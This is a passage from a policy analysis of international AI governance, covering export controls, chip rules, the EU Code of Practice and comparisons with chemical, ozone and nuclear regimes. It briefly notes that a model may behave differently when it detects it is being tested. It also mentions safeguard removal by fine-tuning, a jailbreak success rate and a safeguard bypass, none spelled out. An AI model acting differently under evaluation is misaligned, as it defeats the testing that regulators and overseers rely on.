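Universal membership did not end cheating. In 1997 the members agreed to license every import and export because smuggling had become a serious problem. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) shows that governments were still discussing illegal trade and gaps in licensing. Lundberg et al. also cite evidence that China violated its commitments by increasing its production and use of one banned substance, CFC-11. Scientists noticed the unexpected emissions by measuring the atmosphere.

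Treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste include similar trade rules. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the plastics treaty talks, recommends considering such rules because they encourage governments to join a treaty and stop non-members from benefiting without taking on its obligations.

### Which model fits AI testing

Mutual Acceptance of Data is the best fit for tests of frontier models because it lets regulators share evidence while still making their own decisions. That is about as far as the US, the EU and the UK could go soon. Foreign inspectors would also regularly visit the British institute and its counterparts. India or the United Arab Emirates could join by building a trustworthy testing body, without copying the AI Act.

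But MAD does not require any testing. It saves companies money because national laws already require the studies, and Britain and most of the United States still have no such laws for frontier models. It also does not benefit a developer that gives its weights away and never seeks regulatory approval. The allies would need something like REACH to create demand for tests, and perhaps something like Article 4 if other governments refused to require them.

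REACH makes the importer responsible when regulators cannot act against a foreign chemical maker and the maker has appointed no representative. The allies could take the same approach to open-weight models by requiring a bank or cloud company to show that a model has passed the agreed tests before using it commercially. Open-weight developers would then have some reason to arrange testing, since their business users would ask for the results.

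Agreed methods for testing AI would be hard to write. The OECD began its work on chemicals in 1971 and reached its decision in 1981, and a rat study from that year can still be informative. AI testers cannot rely on a method for nearly as long. A model's score on a weapons test can depend on the wording of the questions, the tools it has and how much effort the testers put in, and a test that was difficult last year may be too easy now. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that animal studies don't have. The rules on laboratory practice would probably transfer more easily than the test guidelines. Governments could agree on what testers must record, how much access they need and who checks their work, while replacing the tests every few months.

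Regulators can also apply a study of one chemical sample to the next shipment, allowing for impurities, because a molecule is the same everywhere. A developer can give a file of model weights a digital fingerprint, but any further training changes the fingerprint. That training can remove safeguards while leaving dangerous knowledge in place. A test report on open weights would therefore have to describe what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, because a criminal may use a modified version.

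Customs officers can stop a drum of chemicals at a port and send a sample to a laboratory, but model weights arrive as a download, and a hosted model may never enter the country. No instrument can detect an untested model the way air samples revealed the CFC-11.

These differences matter most for the trade bans on uncertified countries that Trager and colleagues propose, which extend through a product's whole supply chain. An inspector can at least look inside a phone for an uncertified model, as with a refrigerator containing CFCs. But software written with the help of an uncertified model may contain no trace of it, like a circuit board cleaned with CFCs. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, and the allies would probably have to give up on banning this kind of software.

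## What happened with export controls

Members of the Montreal Protocol withheld CFCs from non-members to get them to join. Export controls usually aim only to stop a rival from getting something. Supporters of conditional access want to restrict chips and models for both purposes, so they need to know whether withholding a technology has slowed those denied it, and whether it has ever led a government to adopt a safety standard.

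### CoCom

The longest attempt by allies to withhold technology together was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its Western European allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. When it ended in March 1994, its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Officials met in Paris and agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists through its own law.

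Every member could veto what went on the lists and any exceptions to them. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Polish steelworks, the French government had to put the sale to the committee, and any delegation could block it. Members requested hundreds of exceptions in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union were warmer, and the United States was one of the heaviest users. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, and they did so for nearly ten years.

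The veto made the lists slow to change, but it also meant that each government had agreed to the rules it enforced. CoCom had little power to hold members to controls they no longer supported. From 1952, largely at American insistence, its members restricted more goods for export to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 to revive its trade with China, most of the others followed, and the committee could not stop them.

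In the most famous breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight large computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers between 1982 and 1984. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the control equipment. The rules covered machines this precise, so the exporters described them in the licence applications as a simpler model. CoCom found out only because a former employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to it in 1985.

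American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Others doubted it, because quieter submarines had appeared before the machines were in use. After the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the following year Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan and Norway both tightened their export laws. The threat of losing American customers got both governments to act quickly, but they had already accepted the rule and only had to enforce it better.

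CoCom also led to something close to conditional access. Neutral countries such as Austria, Finland and Switzerland bought American technology and also traded with the Soviet bloc. In 1985 Congress changed the law so that a country outside CoCom could get the same licensing treatment as a member if it controlled re-exports to a comparable standard. Several neutral governments tightened their controls and got the better treatment.

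Soviet computers stayed years behind American ones throughout the Cold War, and in the 1970s Soviet engineers built a series of machines copied from IBM's. It is hard to say how much of this lag CoCom caused, because central planning also held back many goods that faced no export controls.

### Satellites without American parts

In the late 1990s the United States tightened its controls on satellite exports without its allies, and allied companies took some of the business. The change followed the failures of Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites in 1995 and 1996. The satellites' makers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the failures, and a congressional inquiry concluded that their advice could also improve Chinese missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list, and from March 1999 the State Department licensed their export under the same rules as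 weapons.

Under those rules, if a European satellite contained even one listed American part, its maker needed American permission to send it to another country, and permission for a launch in China was effectively impossible to get. Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore designed satellites without controlled American parts. Its customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets, and the first went up in 2005.

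People still disagree about how much the export controls hurt American satellite makers. The industry often quotes an estimate that their share of commercial communications satellites fell from about 83% before 1999 to about 50% in the years after. But buyers order only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so two or three contracts can move the share by ten points or more. The telecoms crash also cut orders at about the same time, and European makers had already been improving. In a 2007 US government survey, space companies put their lost foreign sales at more than $2 billion over four years, but companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to give a high figure.

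The US government took most commercial satellites off the munitions list in 2014 but kept the restrictions on China. By then Thales Alenia had stopped offering satellites marketed as free of American parts, after one of its American suppliers admitted selling controlled parts without the right licences. Some of these satellites probably contained American parts.

European companies already had the engineers and factories to build a satellite when the controls began, and they still took about six years to launch one. Replacing an advanced AI chip is much harder. But the satellite case is a warning for allies who plan to withhold chips or models, because the company that supplied the alternative was French, and the French government had not agreed to the rule.

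### The chip rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell chips to China if they exceeded set computing and connection speeds. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which developers then preferred for training large models. The rules also restricted sales of the machines that Chinese factories would need to make such chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence.

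Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the United States needed a way to control sales between two foreign companies. It used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to items made abroad with American technology or equipment. If a company in Shanghai designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC needs a licence from Washington to ship it because its factories use American machines and software. The rule applies even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. TSMC obeys partly because it could otherwise lose access to those machines.

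The rule works only if the manufacturer knows who the real customer is. In 2024 analysts opened a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that another Chinese company had ordered from TSMC.

The United States depended more on its allies to control chipmaking machines, because American companies share that market with ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, credits the first Trump administration with pressing the Netherlands to keep those machines from China. In 2023 Japan agreed to restrict other key equipment, although officials and companies in Tokyo worried that Beijing might retaliate, according to Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*. The Dutch government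 introduced controls on more of ASML's machines the same year.

American policy on finished chips has been less steady.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce requires licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the rules to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| January 2025 | It announces the AI Diffusion Rule, covering sales to most of the world |
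| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits |
| May 2025 | It withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Summer 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% |

The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to making access to AI chips conditional. It divided countries into three groups: close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other adversaries could buy none, and the large group in between faced limits. A government in that middle group could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the US on export controls and technology security, and a data centre company could qualify for more chips by meeting security and reporting standards.

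The conditions dealt with the theft and resale of chips, and a developer could have met them without testing any model for dangerous abilities. Nobody found out whether governments would have signed, because the administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, which were in the middle group, had already objected to the idea of being kept a generation behind.

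China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip showed that a country outside the aligned rules can refuse an offer of chips. After Washington allowed the sales in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the United States still allowed H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced chips in China. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it may value access to American chips less than its developers do. An offer of chips in return for safety rules would have to persuade the government as well as the developers.

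### Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

The closest thing the Trump administration has to a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule is Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative it launched in December 2025 with eleven countries. It leans towards promoting American products, and members get help buying American AI products. Judging by the Atlantic Council's description, members seem to have qualified by what they can contribute, such as Japanese and Korean chipmaking, Australian minerals and Gulf money.

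Pax Silica has no safety standard and no means of enforcing one. The Atlantic Council recommends that it develop common standards for AI products. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays a Euronews report. CEPA found the criteria for joining unclear and the commitments vague, and it cites the policy researcher Pablo Chavez's criticism that Washington sold H200s while asking its partners for restraint.

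The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026, during a trip on which he also lobbied against a bill that could stop ASML from selling some machines to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Germany and Greece joined at about the same time (EFE, 2026, *UE, Alemania y Países Bajos se suman a iniciativa de EE.UU*).

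That bill, the MATCH Act, would give allies with large chip industries 150 days to align their controls on China with Washington's. If they did not, the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament in November, "We will not simply be told what to do." Stan calls this a sharp turn for a government that has mostly given way to American pressure.

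Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. Two days later, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (2026).

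European governments have successfully resisted this kind of pressure before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies that used American licences from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the ban in November. ASML may be more exposed than the pipeline suppliers were, because its machines contain American components that it cannot quickly replace.

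As of 5 December 2026, Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act but has not yet done so. Leaders of both houses have agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that the last approval they needed came on 3 December, from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act to require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than banning the work outright.

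The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their advanced chips go. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that support grew after allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing had already objected in July, when lawmakers began to move the measures into the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

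None of the three bills would offer a Chinese developer a way to earn chips. Park argues that Washington should acknowledge the uneven costs of its controls and compensate the allied economies that bear them. CoCom never did this, and the MATCH Act would not either.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

Chinese developers are short of computing power, and even critics of the export controls accept that the controls are part of the reason. The dispute is over how large the shortfall is and how much it affects the developers' models.

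The case for a large shortfall comes mostly from supporters of the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and probably outnumbered them by about a hundred to one.

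The figures do not fit together well. Chips that are four times as capable and a hundred times as numerous would make a gap of 400 to 1, whereas 4% is a gap of 25 to 1. The figures cover different years and different sets of chips, and demand for both has been changing fast, so each could be roughly right. Anthropic also competes with the companies that the controls hold back. The safest reading is that China makes only a small fraction of the advanced computing power that American companies do, and nobody outside the industry knows the fraction with much precision.

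Chinese developers also use more chips than China makes. On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China.

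At roughly $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, the smuggling operation would have involved about 60,000 chips. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips for the final training run of V3, the model it released in December 2024. A single smuggling operation on that scale could equip several developers for training runs like V3's, although newer models need far more chips. It would meet only a small part of the needs of a whole country's data centres.

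Developers can also rent restricted chips. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. This was legal because US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The AI Overwatch Act is meant to close that gap. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use software that can track processors for American audits.

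China's own chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon because its factories have no EUV machines and cannot make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Some people argue that the controls have pushed China to build its own industry. Anthropic replies, correctly, that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls. But Chinese AI companies had much less reason to buy from Huawei when they could buy from Nvidia.

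The model gap is much smaller than the hardware gap. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead, and other measures have also shown a short lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes this as a sign that hardware controls are out of date. It says that DeepSeek made a strong model cheaply through better use of memory and synthetic data, and that Huawei produced a 5G phone in 2023 despite controls meant to prevent it.

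Anthropic thinks Chinese developers stay close to American ones because they smuggle and rent restricted chips and use distillation, which means training on the answers of American models. It says they collect these answers through thousands of fake accounts. It adds that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips, because developers need chips to run the experiments that find those algorithms. It says the American lead could grow to 12–24 months if the allies stopped the smuggling, renting and distillation.

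The defence bill could help settle which account is right. If Congress passes the three measures, the Commerce Department enforces them, and Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2028, Chatham House will have been right that efficiency matters more than chips. If the gap grows to a year or more, the loopholes will have been the main reason it had stayed small. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese developers somewhat but come nowhere near stopping them. A shortage of chips probably hurts them more in serving customers than in training, because training a model is a single large job, while every customer's request needs more computing.

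Delaying outside developers by several months can still be useful. An extra six months of lead would more than cover a three-month wait for safety tests, so export controls could make safety rules at home easier to defend. Anthropic argues that a close race discourages such rules on both sides. This supports slowing outside developers, but gives no reason to think they will become safer.

### When Washington withheld models

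The United States first used export controls to cut off access to finished AI models on 12 June 2026, in an order to Anthropic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that Amazon's security researchers had apparently found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person".

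Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after it sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but he bases his argument on the government's lack of a trusted process for checking claims of danger or choosing a proportionate response.

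Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later, on 30 June.

The government's power to issue the order is doubtful. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the rules about "deemed exports", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A company that gives a foreign engineer the blueprints for a chip has clearly shared the technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. A *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites similarly argues that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

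If the courts agreed with Legion, the US government could still control chips and perhaps model weights, but it would need a new law to withhold hosted models from outsiders. Altman's forum and other plans that offer access to models in return for following the rules would then depend on companies agreeing to withhold their models, or on Congress passing such a law. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with proper emergency powers and a path to mutual recognition with allies.

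According to Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026), the shutdown confirmed European fears about an American "kill switch" and boosted efforts to reduce dependence on American technology. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Évian, delegates talked to Lutnick and other American officials about letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the models despite the order. A diplomatic source cited in Rose, Rinke and Payne's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners could be countries or companies.

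This was a rough form of conditional access, since only foreigners Washington accepted would get the models. But nobody published any conditions. A government cannot become a trusted partner by adopting a safety standard if trust turns out to mean good relations with the White House. The governments at the dinner were already American allies, and several belonged to the EU, whose safety law is stricter than any in the United States. The EU wanted access to Mythos partly to study its risks, so the shutdown cut off some of the people best placed to test the model.

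### What governments have changed to get access

The United States has never offered another government AI chips in return for testing models, so chip controls have not been tried as a way to secure such tests. The controls have not produced the tests as a side effect either. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI, the American testing institute, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models.

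Governments have changed their behavior in return for access when the supplier asked for something specific. The neutral countries that wanted the treatment CoCom members received controlled their re-exports. In the Emirates, the AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment under American pressure, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024 under a binding agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. This is the closest case involving an AI developer, because the agreement covered the responsible development of AI as well as security, but most of what the companies have disclosed about it concerns who can use the technology. In all these cases the buyer promised to keep the goods away from a third party, which is a much smaller concession for a government than regulating its own companies.

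Nuclear trade is the best evidence that a government will accept inspections at home. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that put all their nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. India refused and ran short of uranium. It then negotiated with the United States for about three years, and in 2008 the suppliers exempted it from the rule after it agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors.

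The restrictions had lasted more than three decades by then, and India kept its other eight reactors and its weapons programme closed to inspectors. China might want similar terms for AI, with its commercial laboratories open to foreign testers and its military ones closed. It would also have more bargaining power than India had, because its developers are only months behind and already get some of the chips they need.

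## How AI developers have responded to the rules so far

Frontier developers have had binding EU duties for only sixteen months, but their conduct in that time is direct evidence of how they respond to AI rules, while the regulation of privacy, chemicals and chips offers only analogies.

### Who signed the EU Code

Most of the large American developers signed the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025, some grudgingly. According to TechInformed, Google said the AI Act and the Code could slow European AI, and a Microsoft vice-president said the Act "would benefit from simplification". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained of overreach in the rest, while Meta refused to sign.

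As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories plus xAI. The total was 29 in February, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The firms no longer listed are small, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and none is a known frontier developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral remain on the list.

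Eight of the 21 signatories are American and most of the others are European. No major Chinese developer has signed. The list therefore shows how companies inside the hypothetical bloc respond to one of its members, but it includes almost no outside developers that volunteered.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies signing the EU code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta didn't sign, but it still has to comply with the Act itself. It doesn't seem to object to outside audits as such, because in September 2026 it joined the White House's voluntary accord, which includes them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

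### One framework for every market

A company's signature is weak evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, which requires the company to do the same safety work on the models it sells in São Paulo or Tokyo as on those it sells in the EU.

In the clearest case, OpenAI released a single document in May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both California's law and the EU Code. The framework sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests models against these tiers before deployment, so customers everywhere get a model that has been tested this way.

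The EU's influence is easiest to see in the part on harmful manipulation, which California's law doesn't cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the new document puts manipulation back on the list. So far, though, the EU rule has changed OpenAI's written policy more than its testing. The document sets out no tiers for manipulation, and in it OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing a model beforehand.

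OpenAI has also divided legal responsibility by region. Its American company is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland for complying with the EU Code. OpenAI's promise to update a model's safety report when new evidence undermines it covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. A customer in Brazil may use the same model, but Brazil's government cannot hold OpenAI to the framework. The privacy studies found a similar pattern, with one policy for everyone but stronger rights for Europeans.

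According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company's compliance framework covers California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further than the law. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework in much the same way.

Much of the Code came from its signatories, so not everything they do worldwide can be credited to the EU. Anthropic says that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own policy, and OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presents signing as reinforcing measures the company already had. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* provides independent support. It compared the safety measures in a draft of the Code with companies' published documents and found that, for most of the measures,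 at least five companies already had relevant text.

Better evidence of a Brussels effect would be a practice that no company followed before the Code and that several now follow everywhere. OpenAI's commitment to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models may be an example, though the change is modest.

The frameworks also leave companies a great deal of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not predict what the company would decide, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But if allied rules spread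 frameworks like these to every country, the gain in safety could be small.

The Commission believes that signatories' commitments under the Code extend to models they don't sell in Europe. In April 2026 Anthropic had not yet released its cybersecurity models in the EU. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Code obliges signatories to deal with risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe". If companies accept this reading, the Code reaches further than the Act's market rules. This reading would also give a cautious developer a reason not to sign.

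### What 2,973 companies disclosed

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's July 2026 study, which The Brussels Times cites, covers a much larger group of companies. It used more than 100,000 data points on 2,973 companies, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington*. The data came from public disclosures and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, which describes an earlier study of the same dataset.

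Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the EU AI Act, and 47% of the companies that cited it had their headquarters outside the EU. That widely reported 47% amounts to about 3% of all the companies.

| Group | Share of the group above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies studied | | 2,973 |
| Have an AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
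| Cite the EU AI Act in it | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |
| Are American | 35% | 34 |

About 3% of the sample are non-EU companies that cite the Act. The Foundation says the effect "is not yet broad-based" and is concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives to comply. Information technology firms make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group.

The Act can bind companies headquartered outside the EU. An American software firm with customers in Spain, for example, may be citing a law that binds it, so the 47% mixes legal obligation with voluntary adoption. The figures also come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether any company changed its conduct after the law passed.

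Companies have done less about individual decisions. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to carry out the reviews. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The EU has delayed its rules on high-risk uses, so some of these companies may just be waiting for them to take effect.

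### Products withheld from Europe

No large developer has left the EU over its AI rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still being drafted. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) forecast that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply, and so far they have, apart from Meta's refusal to sign the Code.

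Companies have delayed or withheld particular products instead. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% and 15%. Europeans waited for the top-ranked model only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached EU web users 71 days late, though software developers could use it through the API immediately.

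GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the Act's duties for these models covered only the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the data ended. The number of delays has fallen over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from either market, although they offered some models only to selected organisations.

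The decline supports the view that a large market is enough to make developers comply. GovAI suggests that companies have built up their compliance departments and that regulators have clarified the law, which would make compliance mostly a one-off cost. The decline is weaker evidence that the rules spread to other countries, because delaying a launch in the EU doesn't change anything for users in the US.

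Companies have an interest in blaming regulators for late products, and GovAI had to rely on public sources to identify the causes of delays. CEPA reports that many European policymakers thought companies were slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. In some cases a regulator had clearly intervened. Google postponed its Bard chatbot after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns. In 2024 the same authority asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta then put off its AI assistant, saying that Europeans would get "a second-rate experience" without the data, according to Tech Monitor's *Privacy concerns prompt cancellation of Meta AI European launch*. Meta released a more limited version in Europe in March 2025.

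Competition law has the same effect. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple wanted to phase in its own solution over 18 months. The Commission regarded this as a request for an exemption and refused it, saying that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching.

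None of these disputes was about a test for dangerous abilities. Privacy and competition rules can force a company to change what goes into a product or who can connect to it. A testing rule requires changes only if the test finds a problem, so it should cause fewer withdrawals, although it could still cause delays. GovAI researcher John Lidiard told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that policymakers should account for such delays when designing AI rules.

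Open-weight developers can withhold a model from a region only through its licence, and the files remain just as easy to download there. Meta's licence for the Llama 4 models gives no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans may use products that others build with the models. Tencent, the Chinese technology group, excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models.

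### DeepSeek and foreign regulators

DeepSeek has dealt with European rules differently from Tencent. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China.

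DeepSeek was much more cooperative in South Korea. The Korean regulator found that the company had sent users' personal data abroad without their consent, including their chatbot prompts. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025, stopped sending the prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, revised its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores at the end of April. It later gave Italy's competition authority binding promises to warn users more clearly that the chatbot can invent facts, and the authority closed its case.

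DeepSeek therefore responds to foreign regulators when the change is easy to make and concerns its hosted service. Those regulators did not ask it to test for weapons abilities or change the weights, and it could limit each change to one country. This fits the differentiation that Siegmann and Anderljung expected from Chinese companies.

Several governments, including those of Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, have banned DeepSeek's products from official devices or systems, mainly because of the risk that data would reach the Chinese state. DeepSeek cannot remove that risk by testing its models more carefully, so the bans give it no reason to adopt the allies' safety standards.

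It is less clear that Chinese developers have broken the AI Act's rules for frontier models. By common estimates, DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the 10^25 threshold, so the duties for systemic risk probably never applied to it. Newer Chinese models are more likely to exceed the threshold, but not signing the Code breaks no law. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has signed, and Alibaba's absence is more telling because it has more business in Europe to lose. The Commission's first known inquiries concern American companies, so it has not yet shown how seriously it will enforce the rules against Chinese ones.

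### China's own rules and promises

Chinese developers are regulated at home. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to follow interim measures. If a service could influence public opinion, a criterion regulators interpret broadly, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

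A technical standard sets out the test, which requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These thresholds are firmer than anything in the EU Code.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | China's rules for public services |
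|---|---|---|
| Covers | The most capable models on the EU market | Chatbots and similar services open to the public in China |
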